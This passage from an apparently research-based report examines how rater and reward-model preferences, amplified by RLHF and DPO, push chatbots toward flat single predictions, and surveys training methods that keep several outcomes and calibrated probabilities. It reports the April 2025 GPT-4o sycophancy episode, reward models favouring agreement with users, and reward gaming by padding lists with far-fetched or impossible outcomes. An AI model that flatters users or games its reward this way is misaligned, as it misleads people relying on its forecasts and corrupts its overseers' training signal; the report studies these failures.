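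Further tests can also decide between the candidates. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) used conformal prediction to produce lists of candidate answers from models that classify cancers. When the model's top answer was wrong, the list contained the right one 79.7% of the time. For one breast cancer patient, the candidates differed in the level of HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment, and this difference indicated that the patient needed another HER2 test. No doctors used the lists to make decisions.

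Sevgi, Antaki and colleagues (2025), in *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology*, did study doctors. Nine eye doctors worked on 100 written cases, with three doctors assessing each case. They first wrote down their three likeliest diagnoses and a plan. They then read a response from AMIE, a medical chatbot made by Google, and could revise their answers. The share of cases in which they ranked the correct diagnosis first was:

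| Doctors | Before AI help | After AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 90% | 89% |
| Fellows | 78% | 86% |
| Consultants | 83% | 87% |

AMIE alone was right 83% of the time, about as often as the doctors were before they read its response. Fellows and consultants ranked correct diagnoses significantly higher after reading it, but residents did not. The three doctors on each case also agreed on the leading diagnosis in 77% of cases, up from 66%.

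This study compares the same doctors before and after AI help, so it does not show whether a list is better than a single diagnosis. AMIE gave the doctors a list, with arguments for and against each condition, and a statement of which was most likely. Some of the improvement may also have come from reviewing the case a second time, because no group did so without AI help. The case writers had also built each case around one diagnosis, which makes the candidates easier to tell apart than they often are in a clinic.

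The doctors liked the structure of the responses but often found the lists too long, and asked for more focus on the most likely diagnosis. They also wanted clear warnings about dangerous conditions, even unlikely ones. One example was a painful nerve palsy affecting the eye, which usually has a minor cause but can be a sign of an aneurysm. These two requests conflict if the system selects conditions by probability alone. A cut-off of 15% would remove an aneurysm with a probability of 5%, although it may be the most important item on the list. A good short list therefore needs to account for harm as well as probability.

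Several trials compare doctors with and without AI help. In the randomised simulation reported in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with AI help and 65% without it. The review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes a trial with 50 participants in which GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* calls the earlier evidence limited and mixed. Because the comparison groups had no AI help, these trials cannot separate the effect of a list from the effect of AI advice in general.

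The review also covers 102,059 virtual visits in which doctors saw a list of diagnoses from an AI system. They chose a diagnosis from the list in 84.2% of visits and the top one in 60.9%, so in almost a quarter of visits they chose a lower one. This suggests that doctors do not simply accept the top diagnosis, but the researchers had no independent diagnosis to check whether the doctors were right to pass over it.

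### When a list helps

Accuracy with a list depends on two things:

accuracy = share of lists that contain the right answer × share of those lists from which the person picks it

*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extremes among users who choose from a list of candidate answers. An expert who always recognises the right answer on seeing it will be right as often as the list contains it, for example 90% of the time. If that list has three candidates, someone who picks at random will be right only 30% of the time, and would do better to copy a top answer that is right half the time. These figures leave out right answers that people find outside the list.

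The 2024 experiments fall between these extremes. In the emotion task, the model alone was right 67.2% of the time, and 91.8% of the varying lists contained the right answer. To beat the model, people had to pick the right answer from at least 73% of the lists that contained it, but their results imply that they did so from 64% at most. For the hard familiar photographs with short lists, the model was right 40% of the time and the list contained the right label 90% of the time, so people needed to pick the right label from only 44% of the lists that contained it. They may have done so from as many as 82%. They could compare each suggested object with the photograph, whereas emotions such as approval and admiration are hard to tell apart in a short comment.

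A list therefore helps most when it is short and the person knows, or can find out, something that helps tell the candidate answers apart. For example, if the founders mentioned in the interview that they were talking to a buyer, a list that includes acquisition helps the applicant see why the remark matters. An applicant who knows no more than the chatbot can't pick the right outcome from the list, and needs the probabilities to decide how much to prepare for each one.

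## What raters and users reward, and how training amplifies it

Whether a chatbot gives the applicant those probabilities depends partly on how people rated earlier replies. Raters tend to give lower scores to replies that express doubt, and so do the reward models trained on their ratings. Researchers know much less about how either would score the three-scenario reply, because it expresses doubt but is also longer and more structured than a single flat prediction, and raters often prefer longer, structured replies.

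### What the signals record

Developers have four main sources of feedback. Paid raters compare two replies to the same prompt or score each one. Users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, choose between replies shown side by side, and either keep using the chatbot or stop. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company tests a possible update on a small number of users and looks at all three user signals.

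Of these signals, only continued use could in principle reflect how a forecast turned out. An applicant who took the job because of an unhedged prediction and then saw the company close might stop using the chatbot, but the developer would struggle to connect that to one reply from two years earlier. Developers also update models faster than such forecasts can be checked. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so at that pace it would release about ten before anyone knew whether the start-up had survived.

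A forced choice between two replies also hides how sure the rater was. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that unsure raters who have to answer may record a preference they do not have, and that hurried raters may judge by superficial features. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), such comparisons tend to favour the more assertive or rhetorically striking reply. Someone rating the start-up replies has no correct answer to check them against, so tone and layout may count for more than usual.

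### The penalty on hedges

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found a bias against expressions of uncertainty in four preference datasets used to train a public reward model. They searched the texts for "weakeners", such as "I'm not sure", and "strengtheners", such as "I'm certain". Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), so raters did not show a matching preference for strong wording. In direct comparisons, raters chose texts with weakeners 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners.

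The reward model showed a much clearer pattern. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, each with the opening of an answer, such as the weakener "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86. The flat prediction about the start-up is a plain statement, which is the form that scored highest. People may also read plain statements as confident. When 25 people saw similar openings to trivia answers, they relied on the plain ones nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on those with strengtheners.

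The differences in the human data are small, and they do not prove that raters object to hedges. Writers may hedge more when their answers are worse, so raters could have been rejecting the answers instead. Zhou and colleagues also found that early GPT and Llama 2 models used more weakeners than strengtheners before RLHF and fewer afterwards. This is consistent with a bias in the training signal, although the models they compared had also been through other kinds of training.

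A later experiment kept the answer the same and changed only the wording. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on questions about general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Four were close to the best available, and the fifth was the one from the 2024 study. The researchers compared "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". They reasoned that a good reward model would rank the possible replies in this order:

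1. a correct answer stated directly
2. a correct answer with a hedge
3. a wrong answer with a hedge
4. a wrong answer stated directly

All five models tended to score wrong answers higher when they came without a hedge. The models' accuracy at picking a correct answer over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer had a hedge. A chatbot trained on such scores would learn to state a wrong answer flatly instead of admitting doubt about it.

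The confidence labels that reward models scored highest also matched the models' accuracy poorly. Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers and recorded each reward model's top-scoring label. The correlation between that label and the model's own ability to pick out the right answer ranged from almost zero to 0.35, where 1 would be a perfect match.

The researchers could check the answers to all these questions. A good answer to an open question, such as the start-up's future, includes doubt, so penalizing doubt there could do more harm. But Fein and colleagues did not train any chatbots with these reward models, so their results show a pressure towards unhedged answers, but not how much it would change a chatbot's answers.

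### Named alternatives

A rater who dislikes hedges might still welcome "a 25% chance that a larger firm will have acquired it", because it adds new information. The experiments on hedges did not test this, but public votes offer some indirect evidence.

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, analysed 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes between pairs of replies. An AI system judged which reply in each pair showed more of a given trait, and the researchers compared these judgements with the votes. Their measure, called strength, runs from −1 to 1. Positive values mean that votes tended to go to the reply with more of the trait:

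| Trait | Strength |
|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 0.17 |
| Longer | 0.16 |
| More factually correct | 0.11 |
| More confident statements | 0.10 |
| Acknowledges limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| More avoidant tone | −0.07 |
| More concise | −0.09 |

If every pair had a winner and its two replies differed in confidence, a strength of 0.10 would mean that the more confident reply won 55% of the time. If only half of the pairs differed in confidence, the more confident reply would have won 60% of those.

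The three-scenario reply would probably gain votes for its length and structure and lose some for its lack of confidence. We can't determine which effect would be larger by adding up the figures, because the traits overlap and correlations don't establish what caused a vote. Findeis and colleagues did not measure whether a reply named several outcomes. They found similar preferences about length, confidence and accuracy in PRISM, a collection of conversations about controversial topics.

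They also compared the experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that appeared on Chatbot Arena in spring 2025 with the version Meta released to the public. The arena version's responses were longer in almost every comparison (strength 0.97) and much more enthusiastic in tone (0.95), but only slightly less likely to acknowledge limits or uncertainty (−0.03). If Meta tuned that version to win votes, the tuning affected length and tone far more than expressions of doubt.

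A list of scenarios may benefit more from its layout than from its content. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons used to train reward models. When only one of the two replies had list-style formatting, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. The researchers then had a language model rewrite other replies as lists, keeping the content as similar as possible, and automated judges preferred the list 89.5% of the time. Three scenarios in a list might therefore score well, but so might a single unhedged prediction followed by a list of reasons, so a preference for lists does not by itself reward presenting several scenarios.

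Length is a less reliable advantage. When Fein and colleagues padded correct answers to mathematics questions from about 170 words to about 480, the oldest reward model scored them higher. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the bias toward long answers, were biased against them and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. A reward model like these might penalise the three-scenario reply just for its length.

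A list of scenarios can also score well while being useless. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared replies that made a few specific claims with replies that made many broad ones. The reward models ranked the replies differently from the majority of human raters more than half the time, mostly because they ranked the vague reply higher more often than people did. Training on such scores could produce forecasts like "the company may grow, face challenges or change direction", which would be hard to prove wrong and not help the applicant prepare.

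The closest evidence on replies with several answers comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), in which a language model scored replies to prompts that were too vague to have one clear answer. Replies that gave several possible answers averaged 8.48 out of 10, while replies that asked the user to clarify averaged 6.94, so naming alternatives does not always lead to a low score. However, the paper does not report scores for replies that picked one answer, which might have been higher. The alternatives also arose because the questions were unclear, rather than because the future was undecided.

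A direct test would be fairly simple. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a behaviour to the lower-scoring of two replies, removes it from the higher-scoring one, and checks whether the scores rise and fall as expected. Researchers could do the same with the acquisition and closure scenarios, keeping length and layout constant. It would be unwise to guess the result, because even with the paper's best system for proposing what a reward model likes, fewer than half of the proposals passed both checks.

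### How a small preference becomes a habit

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows that standard preference training amplifies majority preferences. If 55% of raters prefer the flat prediction to the three-scenario reply, a chatbot trained this way on their choices will give the flat prediction far more than 55% of the time.

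Let p be the share of raters who prefer the first of two replies, and let r₁ and r₂ be the replies' scores from the reward model. Most reward models assume that p depends only on the difference between the scores:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Solving for the difference gives:

r₁ − r₂ = ln(p / (1 − p))

For a 55% preference, the difference is only 0.20. Training then looks for a chatbot that earns high scores without moving too far from the original model. A number called β sets how strongly the original model pulls it back. The best compromise gives each reply a probability proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β). Dividing the result for the first reply by the result for the second gives:

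trained odds = original odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Slocum and colleagues report that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. If the original model was equally likely to give either reply, a 55% preference leads to trained odds of (0.55 / 0.45)^10 at β = 0.1. That is about 7.4 to 1, so the chatbot gives the flat prediction 88% of the time. With β = 0.05, it does so 98% of the time. The table shows how often the trained chatbot would give the preferred reply:

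| β | 51% of raters prefer it | 55% prefer it | 60% prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 55% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The same result holds for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

The result also depends on how often the original model gave each reply. If it gave the three-scenario reply nine times as often as the flat prediction, the flat prediction's share after training would be 45% at β = 0.1 and 86% at β = 0.05. The formula doesn't favour single answers, so if 55% of raters preferred three scenarios, training would make those replies just as dominant. The chatbot might then list scenarios even when the evidence clearly pointed to one answer, unless the reward model distinguished open questions from settled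 ones.

The formula describes an ideal end point with only two possible replies. Real training usually stops earlier and involves countless variations in wording. It also relies on a reward model's estimate of people's preferences, which may overstate how strongly they favor one reply. Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets in which several people had rated each pair of replies. Raters' preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, yet reward models scored the replies in these pairs about as far apart as in pairs where raters agreed. If a reward model estimated a 55% preference as 70%, the trained odds at β = 0.1 would be about 4,800 to 1 instead of 7.4 to 1.

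Amplification can be useful when raters disagree because some of them made mistakes, since following the majority then removes errors. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37% of the time in one widely used dataset, and that much of this may be random noise. But Zhang and colleagues examined disagreements by hand and traced more than 75% of them to factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request. An applicant who wants three scenarios is not making a mistake just because slightly more people prefer one answer.

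### Less variety between replies and fewer scenarios within them

Researchers call it mode collapse when training concentrates a model's replies on one or a few answers. Mode collapse reduces variety between replies to the same question, which is different from reducing the number of scenarios within a reply. Suppose 100 people ask about the start-up. One chatbot flatly tells 60 of them that the company will stay independent, 25 that a larger firm will acquire it and 15 that it will close. These replies vary in the right proportions, but each person hears about only one outcome. Another chatbot gives all 100 people the same three-scenario reply, so everyone learns about all three outcomes even though the replies have collapsed completely.

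Most research measures variety between replies. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 replies from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and scored how similar the replies were in meaning. Randomly paired replies to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, one model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar replies. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most of the metaphors compared it to a river, and a smaller group used weaving. Asking several chatbots about the start-up may therefore provide less independent advice than it seems to.

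These scores cannot show whether a reply contains one scenario or three. Some similarity is also expected among replies to the same request, and the researchers had no comparable human replies as a baseline. They also did not compare models before and after preference training, so the results do not show how much of the similarity that training caused.

Other studies have made that comparison, with mixed results. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Kirk and others in which RLHF reduced variety in summaries but made no meaningful difference when models followed general instructions. In later work by Karouzos and others, some models lost the most variety during DPO, while others lost the most earlier, when they learned from example answers.

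Skobelev and colleagues also found that models can have too much variety. They measured how often two separate replies to the same prompt match, and divided the result by the same figure for the answers that the model is meant to imitate. A ratio above 1 means that the model repeats itself too much, while a ratio below 1 means that it varies too much. If the right proportions for the start-up were 60%, 25% and 15%, two answers would match 44.5% of the time:

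0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 0.445

A model that always predicted survival would have a ratio of 1 / 0.445, or about 2.2. One that predicted each outcome equally often would have a ratio of about 0.75. It would predict closure more than twice as often as it should, even though it would seem open-minded.

The researchers trained four small language models on human answers to three large surveys. Before training, three of the four had typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. On programming problems, the ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64, so some models varied too much. With enough examples, the ratios moved close to 1 on the surveys and towards 1 on the programming problems. In separate tests with artificial languages, models trained on limited data could have ratios above or below 1.

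This shows that training does not always reduce variety, but the concern about approval remains. The models learned from examples of people's writing, not from ratings, and Skobelev and colleagues accept that the distortions from preference training persist even with more preference data. Matching human answers is also different from forecasting well. If most people wrongly expected the start-up to survive, a model that reproduced their answers perfectly would also be wrong.

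There is less evidence on whether training removes scenarios from within replies, but an experiment on values suggests one way it might. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. With further training, they also became worse at taking the other side when prompted to, largely because they could no longer identify which answer matched that side. A chatbot trained heavily towards flat predictions might likewise become worse at describing acquisition or closure, even when the applicant asks for alternatives. But the experiment didn't test forecasts, and its training was deliberately one-sided.

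Preference training may distort a model's probabilities even if the model still presents every scenario. Slocum and colleagues argue that this training concentrates a model's choices on the favoured answer, so models tend to show high internal confidence whether or not they are right. If a chatbot based its stated figures on that confidence, it might still list all three outcomes but give survival a 95% chance instead of 60%.

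### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which user approval led it to release a worse model. On 24 April 2025, the company began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably made the problem worse because it can favour agreeable replies. The company called this an early assessment and did not report testing each change separately, so how much the clicks contributed is unclear from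 its account.

The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of approval. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive user signals. It later called this "the wrong call". On Sunday 27 April, it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began returning users to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

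The episode shows that people can approve of replies that serve them badly, and that more data of the same kind may not reveal the problem. Clicks can still be informative, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Forecasts and lists of possible outcomes do not appear in the account, so it is not evidence that users dislike them.

Sycophancy could make a chatbot's forecast depend on what the applicant already believes, without necessarily pushing it towards a single answer. Fein and colleagues found a similar bias in reward models. They selected questions that each model could answer correctly, then added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The five models favoured agreeing with the user 24% to 63% of the time. A chatbot trained on such models' scores might tell a hopeful applicant that the start-up will survive and a nervous one that it will close. Or it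 might give both applicants three scenarios, but tilt the probabilities towards what each expected to hear.

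## Training methods that keep several outcomes in an answer

Developers can avoid rewarding flattery by scoring a chatbot's forecasts against later events, which don't depend on what the user hoped to hear. They can also reward replies that list several correct answers, or change how a reward model treats doubt. Researchers have tested versions of all these methods, but mostly with automatic scores and rarely with the people who would use the answers.

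### Scoring forecasts against what happened

Rewarding a model only for correct predictions gives it no reason to present several outcomes. Suppose the chances in the three-scenario reply are correct, and a model gets one point whenever its prediction comes true. Always predicting independence scores 0.60 points on average, more than any other prediction. The model gets this score even if it never mentions acquisition or closure and sounds certain.

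A proper scoring rule changes this incentive because forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. A common example is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the sum of the squared differences between each outcome's stated probability and its result, which is recorded as 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not.

| What happens | True chance | Score for the 60/25/15 forecast | Score for certainty in independence |
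|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 60% | 0.245 | 0 |
| Acquired | 25% | 0.945 | 2 |
| Closed | 15% | 1.145 | 2 |
| Expected score | | 0.555 | 0.80 |

A forecast that gave each outcome a one-third chance would score 0.667 whatever happened, so exaggerating the uncertainty costs points too.

The certain forecast still gets the better score whenever the company stays independent, which is 60% of the time. Its disadvantage shows only over many forecasts, so developers need many questions with known results. They can use past events, showing the model only information from before each event, instead of waiting two years for each result. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way. Its Brier score improved by 27% and its calibration error halved. It also forecast better than a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters.

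Researchers can also train models on events as they happen. In *FutureWorld* (2026), they trained forecasting agents on real outcomes for eight days in a row and tested each day's version on the same 500 questions. Accuracy generally improved from day to day.

Developers usually combine the score with other rewards, such as a penalty for failing to give a usable probability. *AlphaBet* (2026) proves that honest forecasts remain optimal with such a penalty, as long as it is zero for every valid answer. The size of the penalty can still affect how well training works. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes giving a missing forecast either the worst possible score or the score that a 50% forecast would get. The second option is meant to keep training from collapsing.

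*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that even with proper scores, long training can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, and suggests stopping early. One possible cause is that the model sees the same questions repeatedly and memorises the results. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that the text a model first learned from may also contain the outcomes of past events. A model that remembers an outcome scores very well without learning to forecast.

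Much of this training also uses yes-or-no questions. A model could learn to give the start-up a well-calibrated 60% chance of staying independent without mentioning acquisition or closure. To produce the three-scenario reply, it would also have to learn to name those alternatives.

### Rewarding a set of answers

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained a model to do this with a method they call multi-answer reinforcement learning. The model reasons about a question once and then gives a fixed number of different answers, usually three. In the basic version, it earns a point for each correct answer in the set. A second version asks for a confidence figure with each answer and subtracts a calibration penalty:

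reward = number of correct answers − average of (confidence − result)²

Here the result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the start-up, a list of all three outcomes always contains the one that happens, so the basic version gives that list one point regardless of the probabilities assigned. With the calibration penalty, the reward also depends on those probabilities. The honest forecast has an expected reward of 1 − 0.555/3, or 0.815. Listing the same outcomes but giving independence a probability of 100% has an expected reward of 1 − 0.80/3, or about 0.733.

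Puri and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of task. The medical cases gave a patient's details and symptoms, and often had several acceptable diagnoses. The trivia questions had one correct answer, but the researchers had removed some or all of the passages needed to find it. The programming problems were clear but had several valid solutions. For comparison, the researchers trained a model to give one answer and sampled it three times. They also prompted that model to give three answers at once. The results without the calibration penalty were:

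| Task | Method | Correct answers per set | Top answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | Single-answer training | 0.62 | 50% |
| | Same model, prompted for three | 0.67 | 42% |
| | Multi-answer training | 0.79 | 42% |
| Trivia | Single-answer training | 0.17 | 19% |
| | Same model, prompted for three | 0.23 | 17% |
| | Multi-answer training | 0.27 | 19% |
| Programming | Single-answer training | 0.98 | 29% |
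| | Same model, prompted for three | 0.95 | 35% |
| | Multi-answer training | 1.35 | 49% |

Multi-answer training produced more correct answers on every task, but on medical diagnosis it lowered the accuracy of the top answer from 50% to 42%. A doctor who orders tests to decide between the candidates benefits from the additional correct diagnoses, but a patient who reads only the first one is worse off. Even the better lists contained fewer than one matching diagnosis out of three on average, although the scoring required an exact match and may have rejected some correct answers that were worded differently.

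The loss may come from asking for three answers at once rather than from the new training, since the accuracy of the single-answer model's top answer also fell to 42% when the researchers prompted it for three. A developer might avoid the loss by taking the first answer from a model trained to give one and the alternatives from a model trained to give several, but Puri and colleagues did not test this. The top answer improved on the programming problems, so the loss is not inevitable.

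On the medical cases, the calibration penalty cut the average gap between the multi-answer model's confidence in its top answer and its accuracy from 0.16 to 0.01. On the trivia questions, the gap fell only from 0.38 to 0.31, while a model trained to give one answer with a confidence figure had a gap of 0.13. The multi-answer model's three confidence figures tended to add up to 100%, even though the correct answer was on its list less than 30% of the time. For the start-up, this would be harmless only if the three scenarios covered every possibility. If a merger of equals were also likely, the model would overstate the chances of the outcomes it listed.

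Another limitation is that the model always gives three answers, even when the evidence clearly points to one. Readers therefore cannot learn anything from the length of the list, as they can with conformal prediction.

### Ambiguous requests

One way to vary answer length is to use different rewards for questions with one answer and questions with several. Saparina and Lapata (2025) did this for requests with more than one meaning in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*. For example, if a user asks a film database for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the budget could apply to both genres or only to thrillers. Their model states each reading and gives its answer.

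For ambiguous requests, the reward is recall, the share of valid answers that the reply covers. For clear requests, it is precision, the share of answers in the reply that are valid, so unnecessary alternatives lower the score. The training data needs only the valid answers, not explanations of the different ways to read a request.

On ambiguous database requests, the trained model found every valid answer 74.1% of the time, compared with 58.8% for a model that had learned from examples and 18.3% for a much larger model that was only prompted to look for ambiguity. On clear database requests, training raised the model's precision from 18.8% to 74.7%.

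The results were weaker for questions about a passage of text. After training, the model covered more of the valid answers to ambiguous questions, but its precision on clear questions barely changed, from 40.6% to 40.7%, because it still offered unnecessary alternatives. Saparina and Lapata argue that when safety is at stake, giving extra readings is better than silently choosing a wrong one. That is reasonable for a risky database command, but a user with a simple question may find them tiresome.

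This approach could help if it is unclear what the applicant means by "the company". It is harder to apply to an uncertain future, because a developer has no complete list of valid scenarios to compare with the reply. Lists written by experienced forecasters might serve as a substitute, though they would omit any scenarios the forecasters overlooked.

### From viewpoints to outcomes

Research on Overton pluralism has a similar problem, because no event shows which viewpoints a reply should include. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) used reference lists of viewpoints on social situations, written by a language model and reviewed by people. Their main reward is the share of these viewpoints that a reply covers, and each viewpoint in the reply can match only one on the list. They add a smaller reward for replies whose viewpoints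 differ from one another.

After this training, a model with 3 billion parameters averaged 46.7 out of 100 on an automatic test of how well its replies matched the reference viewpoints. When only prompted to give several viewpoints, the same model scored 27.2 and the far larger GPT-5.4 scored 39.2. But the trained model scored lower than GPT-5.4 on a separate benchmark, so some of its advantage may come from practice on similar data.

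The matching method could also work for forecasts. "A larger firm buys the company" and "a competitor takes it over" are nearly the same scenario, so a reply should not get credit for both. The reference list works less well for forecasts, because a scenario should be included only if the evidence makes it plausible, whereas a viewpoint can be included because people can reasonably hold it. Giving several viewpoints equal space may be fair, but giving closure as much space as survival could mislead the applicant about how likely closure is.

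More variety is not always better, even on questions of opinion. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out that a model can generate many different answers without covering the positions people actually support, and that a narrow range is appropriate when people largely agree. Likewise, if the start-up had already signed a binding sale agreement, a chatbot that still presented three evenly matched scenarios would be less accurate, even if it seemed open-minded.

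### Correcting the reward

Developers could instead keep their usual training and correct the reward model's penalty for hedging. Fein and colleagues compared reward models' internal activity on hedged and direct answers, found a pattern associated with hedging, and removed it before the models calculated their scores.

The correction reduced the penalty in all five models, while their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%. The models still scored direct answers above hedged ones when they could identify the right answer, but scored hedged answers higher when they could not.

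At full strength, a similar correction for stated confidence levels raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. At half strength, the second model's correlation stayed at 0.35.

Fein and colleagues did not train a chatbot with the corrected scores. The correction might have little effect on the three-scenario reply's score, because the reply contains no phrase like "I'm not entirely sure". If raters dislike the reply because it names several outcomes, developers would have to find and remove a different pattern.

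Another correction stops training from favouring a reply just because the model already gives it often. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a common reply earns rewards more often than an equally good rare one, so it can become even more common. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, divide each reward by the fraction of the time the reply appears. Suppose a model answers the start-up question ten times, with eight flat predictions and two three-scenario replies, and each reply earns one point. After the correction, each flat prediction earns 1/0.8, or 1.25 points, and each three-scenario reply earns 1/0.2, or 5 points, so both forms earn 10 points in total.

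Under ideal conditions, this makes each reply's frequency proportional to its reward. If the flat prediction received 0.55 and the three-scenario reply 0.45, the trained model would give them 55% and 45% of the time. The method keeps good replies that are rare, but also some poor ones, because a reply with a tenth of the best reply's reward would still appear a tenth as often. In a simple test with several equally good solutions, ordinary training settled on one of them, while the corrected training found them all. Sinha and colleagues also tested the method on reasoning problems and molecule design, but not on forecasts.

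This correction preserves variety between replies, but a single user may still get only one scenario. To keep several scenarios within one reply, developers would have to include the three-scenario reply among the candidates and give it a high reward.

### Asking the model for several answers

Users can also get several answers from an existing model without new training. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ask a model for a set of responses, such as five, with a probability for each. They argue that preference training narrows what the model gives when asked for one response, but that asking for a distribution can still bring out the variety it learned earlier. In creative writing, the method increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over asking for one response at a time, and people's ratings improved by 25.7%. More capable models benefited more.

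Simply asking for all the answers may work as well as verbalised sampling for making a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the two methods. When GPT-4o listed up to 100 answers to simple questions, it covered 92.8% of the correct ones with the plain prompt and 87.2% with verbalised sampling. A smaller Llama model did slightly better with verbalised sampling, covering 93.8% compared with 92.4% for the plain prompt.

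The probabilities are the main reason to use verbalised sampling for the start-up, but they may not be forecasts. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to name US states, its probabilities closely followed how often each state appeared in a large collection of text. That is useful for recovering variety, but journalists may write about acquisitions more often than about companies that carry on as before. A model that matched the frequencies in its training text could therefore overestimate the chance of an acquisition. Its probabilities would need checking against real outcomes before the applicant relied on them.

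### The risk of padding

A model rewarded for coverage can improve its chances of earning points by adding more answers, even far-fetched ones. A list for the start-up might grow to include a move abroad, a switch to another industry and a merger with its main rival. Fu and colleagues saw something similar when they removed the reward for distinct viewpoints. The model's replies kept getting longer as training continued, yet coverage was slightly lower than with the reward, and more of the viewpoints overlapped.

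Checking each answer is the most direct remedy. Tests can reject a program that does not work, and a reference list can exclude a wrong diagnosis. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) recommends reporting invalid answers and practical costs alongside the number of valid answers, because an answer that passes its checks may still be risky or expensive to use. Open questions are harder to check because a scenario may have been plausible even if it never happened. Checking could involve looking for specific evidence that supports each scenario, such as a shortage of cash in the accounts, but this suggestion is untested.

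A calibration penalty can help by making the model give far-fetched outcomes low probabilities. Puri and colleagues divide the total error by the number of answers, which is safe because they fix that number. If a model could choose the number, it could raise its reward by adding impossible outcomes with probabilities of zero. Adding two to the honest start-up forecast would cut the average error from 0.555/3 to 0.555/5 and raise the reward from 0.815 to 0.889.

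Adding up the errors instead of averaging them would remove this loophole. If an outcome has a true chance of p and the model states that chance honestly, listing it would change the expected reward by:

p − p(1 − p) = p²

Listing closure would add 0.0225, while listing an outcome with a 1% chance would add only 0.0001. With a penalty of 0.01 per item, only outcomes with more than a 10% chance would be worth listing. Training might not follow this calculation exactly, and the penalty would need to be lower for unlikely but serious dangers.

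Developers can also penalise excessive hedging directly. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a method for image captions that counts phrases such as "possibly", "might be" and "A or B". It allows a few per caption, depending on the caption's length, and reduces the reward for each one over the limit. For forecasts, the limit would have to depend on how open the question is, since "acquired or closed" may be what the applicant needs to know. A strict penalty could also lead models to leave out too much. In the paper's experiments, rewards based on one overall score reduced invented details partly because the captions became shorter and omitted more facts.

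### Better questions for users

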